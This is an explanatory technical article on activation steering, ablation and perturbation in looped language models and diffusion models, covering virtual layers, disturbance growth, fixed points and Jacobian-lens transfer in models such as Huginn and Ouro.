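# Steering and ablating networks that run in a loop: how activation interventions behave and how to verify them

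## What does it mean to intervene on a network that runs repeatedly?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and the numbers that pass from one layer to the next are its activations. Activations depend on the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. An activation intervention changes some of these activations while the network is running. Steering does this to control the network's behavior. For example, a well-chosen shift in a language model's activations can make its answers more cheerful or less evasive without retraining. Researchers also intervene to find out what a part of the network does, often by ablation, which means removing something from the computation and seeing what goes wrong.

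Most of these methods were developed for networks that run their layers once per output. Other networks run the same weights repeatedly on a changing state. Looped transformers repeat a block of layers, some reasoning models repeatedly update hidden vectors that stand in for written-out thoughts, and diffusion models repeatedly refine an image that starts as noise or a text that starts as blanks. Anyone intervening on such a network has to choose when to intervene as well as where, and the effect depends on what carries over from one run of the weights to the next.

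### Three operations on an activation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. Both compute an update and add it to the token's vector, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

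h ← h + attention(h), and then h ← h + feedforward(h).

The running total h is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. An edit to the stream can therefore reach every later layer, which makes the stream a convenient place to intervene.

Much of the work on steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction d in the space of these vectors, so that the dot product h·d measures how strongly the concept is present. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, cite an example from ordinary single-pass models, where one direction in the residual stream mediates the refusal of harmful requests. A simple way to find such a direction is to average the activations over prompts that have some attribute, do the same over prompts that lack it, and subtract. With d scaled to length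 1, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, write the two basic edits like this:

- adding a direction: h ← h + αd
- removing a direction: h ← h − (h·d)d

The number α sets how much of d is added. For example, if h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), adding with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and removing gives (0, 4). The two edits behave differently when repeated. A second addition gives (7, 4), while a second removal does nothing because no component along d is left. The length of d also matters. With d = (2, 0), the removal formula would subtract 12 from the first number and leave (−9, 4), which is a strong push in the opposite direction.

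A concept may also occupy more than one direction, in which case the edit has to subtract h's projection onto the whole subspace those directions span. Wang and Reid found that ablating a single direction appeared to have no causal effect, but ablating ten directions did have one. Seeing no effect from ablating one direction is therefore weak evidence that the concept plays no causal role.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one input and records the activation h′ at some place, then runs it on a second input and sets h ← h′ at the same place. This doesn't require a direction. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands and the second asks the same about the Eiffel Tower. If the patched run answers "Rome", the activation at that place carried enough information to determine the answer. Patching is less selective than adding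 a direction because it copies the whole vector, including any information unrelated to Italy.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild an activation h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where b is a constant and nearly all of the weights a are zero for any given h. Each direction f is an SAE feature, and people label the features by looking at the inputs on which they are active. To set feature i to a new level a*, one adds (a* − aᵢ)fᵢ to h. This is ordinary addition of a direction, but the amount added depends on how active the feature already was.

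### Four kinds of repeated computation

All of the networks in question fit one equation:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), input)

Here s(t) is the state that one iteration passes to the next, and F is the repeated network plus any fixed rule that turns its output into the next state. The iteration number t counts up from the start of the run, though diffusion papers often count down. In some networks, F also takes t or fresh random noise as input.

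| Network | One run of F | State | Input | Between iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | a shared block of layers | a hidden vector per token | the prompt | overwrites every vector; only some designs re-read the prompt |
| Latent reasoning | the whole model | the newest hidden vector, plus the earlier ones | the prompt | keeps everything and adds one vector |
| Image diffusion | a denoising network and an update rule | a noisy image | usually a text prompt | overwrites the image bit by bit; re-reads the prompt |
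| Masked text diffusion | a transformer and a rule for filling blanks | a partly masked text | the prompt | keeps the tokens already filled in; re-reads the prompt |

In a looped transformer, the state is the residual stream. The output of the block's last layer goes back into its first layer, so editing the stream edits the state. As the model generates text, it also stores attention keys and values for earlier tokens, which later tokens use. Standard software keeps a separate set for each layer in each loop, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). Editing one token's stream in the third loop also affects the keys and values that later layers store for that token, which in turn affect the tokens after it.

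Some researchers also use "latent reasoning" for looped transformers, but the table's case covers only models that feed a hidden vector back as their own next input. In its survey of related work, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, Coconut, in which the model adds a "continuous thought" to the sequence in place of a word and derives it from the last layer's hidden vector at the previous step. The prompt and earlier thoughts stay in the context unchanged, where later steps can attend to them, so a thought altered by an intervention remains available in that form for the rest of the run. Each iteration also corresponds to one position in the sequence, since the third iteration produces the third thought.

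An image diffusion model starts from random noise. At each iteration, or denoising step, the network takes the current image s(t) and estimates the noise n in it. A common update rule first computes the clean image implied by this estimate, c = (s(t) − b(t)·n)/a(t), and then mixes a smaller share of the noise back in to get s(t+1) = a(t+1)·c + b(t+1)·n. Over the run, a rises towards 1 and b falls towards 0. Many systems run this process on a compressed version of the image. The network receives the text prompt again at every step.

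In masked text diffusion, the answer begins as a row of mask symbols. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once, and a rule chooses which predictions to keep, often the most confident ones. Keeping a prediction is called commitment. The other positions stay masked until a later step. In the basic scheme, a committed token never changes, though some variants can mask it again.

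Unlike a looped transformer, both image and masked-text diffusion networks normally discard their inner activations at the end of each step and pass on only the image or text. An edit to an activation can therefore affect the next step only by changing that image or text. Almost any edit changes an image at least slightly, but an edit may leave masked text unchanged. If the rule commits the same tokens as it would have without the edit, the next step starts from the same text.

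### Huginn and Ouro

Much of the evidence on intervening in loops comes from two looped language models. Both are research models of modest size, but companies have since used the design in products. Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) quotes an announcement in which Z.ai describes GLM-5.4 as its first looped transformer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model that runs its middle layers three times for every token.

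Huginn comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, in three groups. A two-layer prelude P turns the prompt x into an encoding e. A four-layer core R then runs r times, and a two-layer coda C turns the final state into probabilities for the next token:

- e = P(x)
- s(0) = random noise
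- s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r
- next-token probabilities = C(s(r))

At the start of each iteration, a matrix maps the concatenated state and e, each 5,280 numbers per token, to a single vector of 5,280 numbers, which the core takes as input. The user can choose the number of iterations, r. In training, r varied randomly around a mean of 32, at which the eight layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. The training loss was computed only on the output after the coda, and gradients were backpropagated through at most the last eight iterations.

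Geiping and colleagues explain why e is supplied at every iteration by comparing the loop to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and needs the data at each one. If e entered only at the start, the result would depend only on the starting point. They wanted the loop to settle into the same final state wherever it begins, which is the purpose of the random s(0). They also noticed that the design resembles diffusion and tried two variants that were closer to it. Adding fresh noise at every iteration did not help, and giving the core the iteration number produced models that could not extrapolate.

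Ouro-2.6B, from Zhu and colleagues, runs all 48 of its layers four times. Only the token embedding and the output head, which turns vectors into word probabilities, are outside the loop. Its vectors have 2,048 numbers. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops but cut the number to four after the loss spiked. They guessed that many iterations in a row had amplified small perturbations in the training signal.

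The important difference from Huginn is that Ouro's training loss includes a next-token prediction from the output head after each of the four loops. A small component called the exit gate estimates after each loop whether the model could stop there. These estimates set the weights of the four predictions, and an extra term in the loss keeps the weights from piling up on the last loop. The state at the end of every loop therefore has to be readable by the output head. When Wang and Reid applied the head to the state after the third loop, its top prediction matched the model's final one for 92% of tokens. Just one layer before the end of the fourth loop, the match was only 71%, so readability is largely confined to the loop ends, where the loss was applied.

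### Carry loops and re-read loops

Olszowiec and colleagues sort looped models by how often the prompt enters the loop. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and afterwards exists only inside the state: s(t+1) = F(s(t)). Ouro is a carry loop, and so is LoopUS, a conversion of an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model. In a re-read loop, the encoded prompt enters again at every iteration. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo are re-read loops.

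The re-read models in their study also start from random noise and train with a random number of iterations, but a model can re-read its input without a random start. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) uses a small looped transformer that starts from the embedded input and adds it back at each iteration, s(t+1) = F(s(t) + s(0)). Separating these features matters when Huginn and Ouro behave differently under intervention, because the two models differ in how they treat the input, which states training supervises, how many layers the loop contains and their training recipes. Wang and Reid found that a concept the model has worked out stays readable from one iteration to the next in Huginn but does not carry over between Ouro's loops. They trace the result in Ouro to its supervised loop ends, but because the models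 differ in so many ways, they do not attribute the persistence in Huginn to the re-read input specifically.

Wang and Reid showed how much the re-read input matters in Huginn itself. They ran the core sixteen times and, from some iteration onwards, replaced the encoding e with that of a prompt that differed in one word, leaving the existing state unchanged. The model's final answer switched to the one for the new prompt in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came as late as iteration 12. If the state stored finished results, the old answer should have had a good chance of surviving. They conclude that Huginn keeps recomputing its content from e, with a memory of about two iterations.

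A loop that re-reads its input thus offers a second target for intervention, the input path, which may be more powerful than the state. If we add a direction to e once, just after the prelude, every iteration reads the altered e. In Ouro, the same edit to the embeddings enters the loop only at the start, and it affects later iterations only if it persists in the state.

### Why "layer 7" is no longer one place

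In a single-pass transformer, "add d at layer 7" is a complete instruction apart from the choice of tokens. In Ouro-2.6B layer 7 fires four times, on four different states. Wang and Reid give each firing its own number, as if someone had unrolled the loop into one long stack, and call the result a virtual layer. For Ouro, counting layers and loops from zero,

virtual layer = 48 × loop + layer.

Physical layer 7 then corresponds to virtual layers 7, 55, 103 and 151, and the four loops end at virtual layers 47, 95, 143 and 191. In Huginn, core layer i at iteration k is virtual layer 2 + 4k + i, and sixteen iterations give 68 virtual layers in total. The physical and virtual numbers are easy to confuse. Huginn's physical layer 7 is the last layer of the coda and fires once, as virtual layer 67, while virtual layer 7 is the core's second layer on its second firing.

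Standard recording software attaches to the physical layer, and in a loop it may keep only the last iteration's values without warning. Someone who trains an SAE on "layer 7" has to decide which firings to collect activations from.

An intervener on a repeated network therefore has to settle:

- the layer, or else the state itself at the boundary between iterations
- the iteration
- the position, which may be a token in the prompt, a token in the answer or a region of an image
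- the dose α at each iteration; the rule that sets it is the schedule
- whether the intervention is one-off, at a single iteration, or sustained, at every iteration in some range

Timing alone gives many options. Ouro's four loops allow four one-off interventions and six sustained ones over consecutive loops, while Huginn's 16 iterations allow 16 one-off interventions and 120 sustained ones. A sustained addition at dose α over four loops adds four times as much in total as a one-off addition at α, so any advantage it has may come from the larger total. Removal has no fixed total to match, because each removal takes out whatever has come back along d since the last one.

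An edit to the weights of a looped network is always sustained, because the same weights run at every iteration. For example, to stop a layer from writing along d, one can replace its output matrix W with W − d(dᵀW), which removes the d component from everything the matrix produces. Making this edit to layer 7 of Ouro alters virtual layers 7, 55, 103 and 151. An edit to the activations can instead act at virtual layer 103 alone. The other three virtual layers then keep their original computation, although virtual layer 151 will work on a state that the edit may have changed.

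## Does a change grow, fade or persist as the network keeps running?

How much of an edit is left at the end of a run depends on what each further iteration does to it. One way to follow this is to compare two runs on the same input, with the same random numbers, where only one run contains the edit. If the unedited run is in state s(t), the edited run is in state s(t) + δ(t), and δ(t) is the disturbance. After one more iteration,

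δ(t+1) = F(s(t) + δ(t), input) − F(s(t), input).

When δ is small and F is smooth, the right-hand side is close to Jδ(t). Here J is the Jacobian of F, a matrix that lists how fast each number in the next state changes as each number in the current state changes. If the intervener also adds a vector v at every iteration, then

δ(t+1) = Jδ(t) + v.

J depends on the state, so it generally differs between iterations. If J were constant, a one-off change δ(0) would become Jⁿδ(0) after n iterations, and a sustained change v, added at every iteration, would build up to (I + J + J² + … + Jⁿ⁻¹)v, where I is the identity matrix.

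### One number over 16 iterations

Suppose the state is a single number, so that J is just a factor a. A one-off change of 1 becomes aⁿ, and adding 1 at every iteration gives (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a) in total, or simply n if a is exactly 1. Over 16 iterations:

| Factor a | One-off change of 1, after 16 more iterations | 1 added at each of 16 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
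| 1.05 | 2.2 | 23.7 |

The middle column gives amplification ratios, each the size of a disturbance after some further iterations divided by its size when introduced. Raising the per-iteration factor from 0.9 to 1.05 multiplies the one-off result by about 12 but the sustained result by only about 3, so without knowing the factor, it is much harder to choose the right size for a one-off edit.

With a = 0.9, the sustained change can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the loop runs, because at that size each iteration removes as much as the intervener adds. With a = 1.05 there is no such ceiling. Timing matters too. A one-off change of 1 with only four iterations to go ends at 0.66 in the shrinking loop and 1.2 in the growing one, so waiting helps in the first case and hurts in the second. (A late edit also leaves the network less time to do anything with it.)

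### Why real networks depart from this

A real J acts differently on different directions. If it multiplies the first number of the state by 1.1 and the second by 0.5, the edit (1, 1) becomes roughly (4.6, 0) after 16 iterations. Most of what survives lies along the growing direction, even if the edit was meant to change a different one. A disturbance can also grow before it fades. In a loop where the new x is 0.5x + 2y and the new y is 0.5y, a disturbance that starts at (0, 1) goes to (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125), and keeps shrinking toward zero. The matrix's long-run growth factor, called its spectral radius, is 0.5 here, which doesn't show the early doubling.

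Normalisation complicates this further, because Huginn and Ouro both rescale the state to a standard size. Suppose the state is (1, 0) and the network always rescales it to length 1. Adding (2, 0) then has no effect. Adding (0, 1) gives (0.71, 0.71), and adding (0, 10) gives (0.10, 0.995). Making the addition ten times larger raises the added component by less than half and removes most of the original component.

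The linear equation also cannot describe a loop with several attractors, meaning several states where the loop can come to rest. For example, s(t+1) = tanh(2s(t)) comes to rest at about 0.96 or −0.96. From 0.96, the effect of a push of −0.9 disappears within about ten iterations. A push of −1.0 takes the state past zero, and it then settles at −0.96 and stays there. Small disturbances around 0.96 are multiplied by about 0.17 at each iteration, so measuring them would not reveal that a larger push can have a permanent effect.

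Discrete choices make the response to a disturbance discontinuous. In masked text diffusion, a disturbance vanishes if it changes no committed token. If it changes one, the basic scheme keeps that token to the end, so that change neither grows nor fades (its factor is exactly 1).

### Small noise in the middle of a run

Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, estimated the factor by adding Gaussian noise, with 10% of the state's norm, at an intermediate iteration. They then measured ‖δ(g)‖/‖δ(0)‖ over later iterations, where δ(0) is the initial disturbance and g counts iterations. They worked mostly on Sona, their own 543-million-parameter model, which runs two blocks of layers four times each. For comparison, they added the same noise to Huginn and two ordinary transformers, treating each layer of the ordinary transformers as an iteration.

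The per-iteration ratio was 1.067 for Sona, meaning a disturbance grew, and 0.892 for Huginn, meaning it shrank. If Huginn's ratio held throughout, a disturbance would fall to 16% of its size over 16 iterations. The ordinary transformers had ratios of 1.011 (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and 1.060 (Qwen3-1.7B), so mild growth also occurs in networks that don't repeat their weights.

That extrapolation is shaky, though, because Dau and colleagues also state that Qwen3-1.7B amplifies a disturbance more than 80-fold across its 28 layers, whereas 1.060 compounded 28 times gives only about 5-fold. So the tabulated ratio can't be a simple compounding rate, and it seems safer to rely on whether each model's ratio is above or below 1 than on the exact values.

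Changes may shrink in Huginn because its training varied the number of iterations, which rewards a loop for ending in the same place however many times it runs. To test this, the team trained two copies of Sona for another 1,000 steps, one at its usual depth and one at random depths. The ratios were 1.069 at the usual depth and 1.053 at random depths. Random depth therefore made little difference, but 1,000 steps is a small addition to the 40,000 Sona had already had. Huginn also differs from Sona in size, training data and core design, and the cause is still unknown.

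### Large noise at the start

Olszowiec and colleagues tested much larger disturbances on eight looped models. They scaled Gaussian noise to a multiple of the norm of the state entering the loop, so noise at level 4 is four times as long as the state. They used levels from 0.25 to 12 on carry loops and from 4 to 50 on re-read loops. They took 100 prompts from each of several datasets, covering harmful requests, chat, trivia and exam questions, and compared one clean answer to each prompt with three noisy answers per level. The main text describes adding noise only to the last prompt token, but the appendix defines the noise over all prompt tokens, which would be a much broader attack.

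The four Ouro models still gave sensible answers at level 1, though in rather different words. At level 2 the text was often still fluent, but some trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, became unreliable. At level 4 every carry loop collapsed. On the safety datasets, word overlap with the clean answer was at most 4%, and between 46% and 89% of answers were broken text. Others were fluent but off topic, such as a maths problem or a piece of Python. Even at level 50, the re-read loops gave broken and on-topic answers at about the same rates as in clean runs, and overlap with the clean answers was still 39% to 77%.

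The noise hit different things in the two groups, so the results don't show that re-read loops are tougher. A carry loop starts from the embedded prompt, so large noise destroys the only copy of the prompt. The re-read loops in this study start from random numbers. Adding noise to that starting vector only produces a longer random vector, and the prompt still arrives undamaged at every iteration. Adding noise to the encoded prompt e in Huginn would be closer to the Ouro test. The experiment does show that these re-read loops recover from an extremely bad start.

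Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that neither the number of iterations nor smoothing the state between them predicts robustness, although more iterations might give a loop more time to recover and smoothing might damp disturbances. LoopUS runs for up to 20 iterations and has a smoothing gate, but it was as fragile as Ouro. Parcae ran for only eight iterations and was as robust as the other re-read loops. These results are enough to reject either property as a reliable predictor, but eight models from four families are too few to show that neither ever helps.

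The team also looked inside the loop. They divided the difference between noisy and clean states at each iteration by the difference at the first iteration, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

| Model | Difference at the last iteration, relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Rec-OLMo | 0.71–0.91 |
| Huginn | 0.93–0.97, after rising to 1.08–1.10 |
| Parcae | 0.97–0.98 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.96–1.02 |
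| Ouro-1.4B | 1.05–1.09 |
| LoopUS | 9–10 |

Huginn appears to shrink disturbances far less here than in the measurement by Dau and colleagues, but the two ratios measure different things. Once the noisy answer differs from the clean one by a single word, the two runs are processing different text, so their states should differ however strongly the loop damps disturbances. An amplification ratio for the loop itself must compare runs on the same tokens, for example by measuring only the first token after the prompt or by feeding both runs a fixed text.

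LoopUS differs from the other networks. Without noise, its state settles for essentially every token, meaning that its last few steps are less than a quarter as long as its first few. At noise level 4, when most of its answers were already broken, its state still settled for essentially every token, but in a different place than it does without noise.

### Fixed points

A fixed point is a state s\* that an iteration leaves unchanged, so F(s\*, input) = s\*. The layers inside the loop can still change the vector, as long as together they return it to s\*. Suppose the block has two layers, B₁ and B₂, with B₂(B₁(s\*)) = s\*, and let y = B₁(s\*) be the vector between them. A full pass starting from y gives B₁(B₂(y)) = B₁(s\*) = y, so y also comes back unchanged. With any number of layers, the vector likewise goes through the same cycle of values, one after each layer, at every iteration.

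Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for such cycles in four models, using 256 school maths problems. They ran each loop for 128 iterations and measured how far earlier states were from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model, all re-read loops, approached their final cycle quickly, while Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. Blayney and colleagues also prove that a layer's attention pattern changes between iterations by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, so attention settles along with the state.

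A few tokens never reach a fixed point. Their states cycle over several iterations or drift steadily in one direction, as Geiping and colleagues had already noticed in Huginn. This happened to about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens without a system prompt and 0.14% with a long prompt describing a persona, according to a detection rule whose thresholds the researchers tuned by eye.

Now suppose that, for a given input, every starting state leads to the same fixed point. An edited state is then just another starting state, and the loop carries it to the same s\* as before. If each iteration shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a factor c < 1, a one-off disturbance is no larger than cⁿ times its original size after n iterations. A sustained edit behaves differently because it moves the fixed point. Setting δ(t+1) = δ(t) in the linear equation gives

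δ\* = (I − J)⁻¹v,

which for a single number with a = 0.9 is the ceiling of 10v. The shift lasts as long as the intervener keeps adding v. In a re-read loop, a single edit to the encoded prompt moves the fixed point too.

Even in such a loop, a one-off edit to the state can affect the output. Too few iterations may remain to erase it, and it may also change the stored keys and values that later tokens use.

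A carry loop can't completely erase the effect of its starting state, because it receives the prompt only through that state. If every starting state led to the same fixed point, every prompt would eventually get the same answer. A useful carry loop must therefore preserve at least the differences in state that distinguish prompts, and an edit along one of those directions can persist for the same reason. Ouro runs only four times, so it could still work if those differences shrank somewhat. Still, the need to preserve them is a reason to expect carry loops to be more vulnerable to edits, however they are trained. This is also consistent with LoopUS, whose noisy runs settle without recovering the answer.

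Blayney and colleagues showed that the state settles in unedited runs, but this doesn't establish that an edited state would settle in the same place. The noise experiments on Huginn provide some of the missing evidence, though the recovery wasn't perfect. At noise level 50, word overlap with the clean answers was about 63%. A leftover difference in the state could occasionally change a close choice between two words, after which the answers diverge.

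### What makes a loop converge

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer models with random weights and ran them with and without the re-supplied input. Every version was unstable without it. Adding it made most of them stable, but not those that used Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers. Re-supplying the input therefore helps a model reach a fixed point but doesn't guarantee that it will.

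For models that don't normalise the state between layers, they partly explain this by writing the loop as

s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·e + R(s(t), e),

where A is the part of the state that passes straight through, B·e is the fresh input, and R is everything nonlinear. Without re-supplied input, A is the identity matrix, with a spectral radius of 1, so the direct path never forgets anything. The matrix that combines state and input brings the radius below 1. In three converted models it was between 0.45 and 0.52 after training. These are not amplification ratios, because R also responds to a disturbance and may enlarge it. The equation does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the state.

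In a more controlled test, the team varied only A. They trained small Parcae-style models in which A was a single number between 0.25 and 1, using at most 16 loop iterations, and then ran them for up to 128. At 0.25, the size of the state and the quality of the predictions stayed steady. At 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the trained range. All of these models re-read the input, so re-reading was not enough to keep them steady when the direct path carried the previous state forward in full.

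### Weakening and swapping Huginn's input

If Huginn settles into a state that depends on its input, changing the input partway through a run should change where it settles. The swap experiment supported this, since the answer matched the new prompt every time. Wang and Reid also tried weakening e instead of replacing it.

They multiplied e by a constant from some iteration onwards. At 0.75, at least seven of eight prompts still gave the original next token. At 0.25 or below, none did, even when the weakening covered only the last four of 16 iterations. In runs where e dropped to zero from iteration 8, they also tracked where the concept the model had worked out ranked among all possible tokens. Its median rank was 11 through iteration 7. It fell to 2,749 at iteration 8, so the concept was unreadable after one iteration without input, and then to around 40,000, which is chance level.

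On its own, this result could have another explanation. The core had always received e at full strength, so it may have malfunctioned at a quarter of that strength and ruined an answer that the state held. The swap is more convincing because both encodings are normal inputs, although Wang and Reid used only three pairs of prompts, each swapped in both directions. The old answer lost its high rank within about two iterations, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

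Content can therefore be present at every iteration of Huginn without any single iteration's copy being important. Removing a concept from the state once leaves its source untouched, so the next iterations can rebuild it. We also can't infer much about how long an added concept would last from one that stays readable throughout an ordinary run.

### What random noise leaves out

Results for random noise may be a poor guide to steering, which adds a chosen direction. Ouro's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only about 1/√2048, or 2%, of its length along any particular direction d. Noise at 10% of the state's norm therefore moves the state along d by only about 0.2% of that norm. The noise ratio is an average over thousands of directions, nearly all irrelevant to the steered concept.

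An average over directions can be misleading. Suppose that each iteration multiplies ten of the 2,048 directions by 1.1 and the rest by 0.9. After 16 iterations, random noise will have shrunk to about 0.37 of its original size, and the experimenter might reasonably call the loop stable, but an edit along one of the ten directions will have grown 4.6-fold. A loop can also preserve most of a random disturbance but quickly cancel the one component that the experimenter cares about.

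Some evidence suggests that looped models treat meaningful directions differently, though it comes from removing directions rather than adding them. Wang and Reid removed the ten concept directions that best accounted for the state and, as a control, ten directions belonging to random words. Of the 42 questions Ouro had originally answered correctly, it still got 37 right after the control removal but none after the concept directions were removed. Huginn still got 26 of its 28 right after the control removal and 1 after the concept removal. The concept directions probably also carried more of the state's length than the random ones, so part of the gap may come from the size of the edit.

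Neither noise study compared noise with a meaningful direction. This comparison would take little compute. One could add either d or one of several random vectors of the same length at the same iteration, keep the tokens fixed, and track both the total disturbance and its component along d.

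## Does the same direction mean the same thing at every iteration?

Suppose someone finds a direction for "Italy" in Ouro's third loop and wants to add it in the second. Both loops use the same weights, so every matrix in the block acts on that direction in the same way. But the layers are nonlinear, so their response to the direction also depends on the rest of the state, which differs between loops. An edit in the second loop also passes through one more loop before the output. Shared weights don't guarantee that the block makes the same amount of progress each time, either. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a looped transformer, trained to follow a path through a graph, that advances mainly one node per loop on some inputs and two on others.

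A direction d can carry over to a new iteration for reading, meaning that h·d still measures the same concept, or for writing, meaning that adding d still has the same effect. A direction that carries over for one may not carry over for the other.

### The Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid compared iterations with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had developed on an ordinary transformer. The Jacobian in the previous section described one iteration on one input. The lens covers any stretch of the unrolled network and averages over many inputs:

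J(v→t) = average of ∂h(t)/∂h(v)

Here h(v) is a token's vector at virtual layer v, and h(t) is the vector at a later target layer t. The average runs over 1,000 text passages of 128 tokens each.

To read a state, one multiplies h(v) by J and applies the output head, which gives the words that the state favours at the target. To write, one starts from the vector u that the output head uses to score a word. The word's lens direction at layer v is

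d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖.

For small changes, a step along d raises the word's score at the target more, on average, than a step of the same length in any other direction. Swapping one concept's direction for another's changed Ouro's answer as intended in up to 38% of trials, so these directions have some causal effect.

Averaging limits how far from its target a lens works. If a nudge raises a value in the target on one prompt and lowers it on another, the average is near zero even though both effects are real. On a scale where a map that changes nothing scores 1, Ouro's averaged maps score 1.24 one layer before their target but only 0.13 to 0.3 from more than a loop away. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output produced only punctuation in the first three loops, but when Wang and Reid aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, they found relevant words from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, a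 lens works only within about two iterations of its target. A readout without relevant words may therefore mean only that the target is too far away.

### Two frames of comparison

Wang and Reid tested whether the same physical layer has the same map every time it runs. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of maps, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The answer depends on where the maps end.

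| Maps compared | Same layer or same distance from target | Comparison pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, to the final output | 0.676 | 0.711 (all pairs) |
| Ouro, to the end of each loop | 0.885 | 0.716 (different distances) |
| Huginn, to the end of an iteration | 0.9991 | 0.43 (one iteration out) |

Measured towards the final output, Ouro looks like a network with 192 different layers. Similarity falls steadily with distance, from 0.989 for neighbouring layers to 0.804 for layers 48 apart and 0.087 for layers 190 apart. It does not rise at 48, 96 or 144, where the same weights recur. The average similarity between two passes through the same layer is slightly below the average for all pairs. Distance alone could explain this, because two passes through the same layer are on average 80 virtual layers apart, while two arbitrary layers are only about 64 apart.

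Measured towards the end of each loop, the maps do repeat. The match is closest between loops 3 and 4, at 0.988.

Both results follow from the chain rule. On any one prompt,

J(v→final) = J(loop end→final) · J(v→loop end).

The right-hand factor can repeat in every loop, but the left-hand factor changes because it covers three further loops for a layer in loop 1 and none for a layer in loop 4. For averaged maps, the equation is only approximate. It holds well in Ouro, where the product and the directly fitted map had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00, so one can fit a short map for each loop and multiply them. In Huginn the similarity was only 0.25 to 0.84, so long-range maps need to be fitted directly.

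Researchers should label a direction by its distance from the end of its iteration. For example, layer 30 of Ouro's third loop (virtual layer 126) and layer 30 of its fourth loop (virtual layer 174) are both 17 layers before the end of their loops. Wang and Reid conclude that researchers can fit a lens at one iteration and reuse it at the others, which would reduce the work of covering a whole run to that of covering one iteration.

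Even when a direction can be reused across loops, an edit made in one loop does not necessarily carry over to the next. Wang and Reid used a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country and confirmed that "Italy" was readable in the middle of both loop 2 and loop 3. They then applied the average map from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. The resulting "Italy" component was only about a tenth as large as the one actually present in loop 3, while the vector as a whole kept 27% to 46% of its size. The third loop seems to compute "Italy" again, so maintaining an edit will probably require applying the direction separately in each loop.

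Each similarity score summarises a whole matrix, so the direction for one particular word may vary more than you would expect from 0.885. Huginn's 0.9991 compares lenses aimed at iterations 8 and 12. By then its state changes much less between iterations than at the start, and since the Jacobian depends on the state, we would expect near-identical maps. The maps for the first few iterations could still differ.

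### The first loop is different

A more direct test is to learn a direction in one loop and use it unchanged in another. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this on a version of Ouro-2.6B with extra reinforcement learning. The task was for a probe (a small linear classifier trained on the activations) to pick the best of several candidate answers to each question. Guessing would succeed 28% of the time.

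Probes trained and tested in the first loop succeeded 40% to 43% of the time, depending on the layer, and those trained and tested in the second loop succeeded 56% to 58% of the time. When Kirin moved the first-loop probes to the fourth loop, they did 11 to 21 percentage points worse than probes trained there. Probes moved from the second and third loops were within 2 points of the fourth-loop probes.

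Kirin thinks that answer quality is represented along mostly the same direction in the first loop as in the fourth, but that the signal in the first loop is so weak that a probe trained there estimates the direction badly. When Kirin applied probes trained in the fourth loop to the first, they worked about as well as probes trained in the first loop at two of the three layers, and about 5 points worse at the earliest. An unrelated direction would have lost 12 to 15 points.

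In the first loop, however, there is little signal to test. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33% to 42%, and Kirin has not found out why. At the earliest layer, the real first-loop probe beat its shuffled control by only 6 points. First-iteration probes also transfer poorly in Huginn, where one did 9 points worse at iteration 8 than a probe trained on that iteration. A direction that works well for probing may still be useless for steering. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction in Ouro, several of them based on probes, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded.

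### Attention heads keep their roles

Each layer's attention has several heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens it draws information from. A head that copied from the previous token in one loop and from a distant fact in the next would write different kinds of information with the same weights. Olszowiec and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that some heads in looped vision models switch roles like this, and they looked for the same behavior in eight looped language models.

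They described every head in the last layer of the looped block with eight numbers at each iteration. Four are the shares of attention on the current token, the previous token, the first token and the more recent half of the text. The others measure how far back the head attends on average, how strongly its attention is weighted towards nearby tokens, and, in two ways, how widely its attention is spread. They then divided the distance a head's numbers moved across iterations by the distance between heads. A ratio of 0 means the head's role stays fixed, and a ratio near 1 means the head changes across iterations about as much as heads differ from one another.

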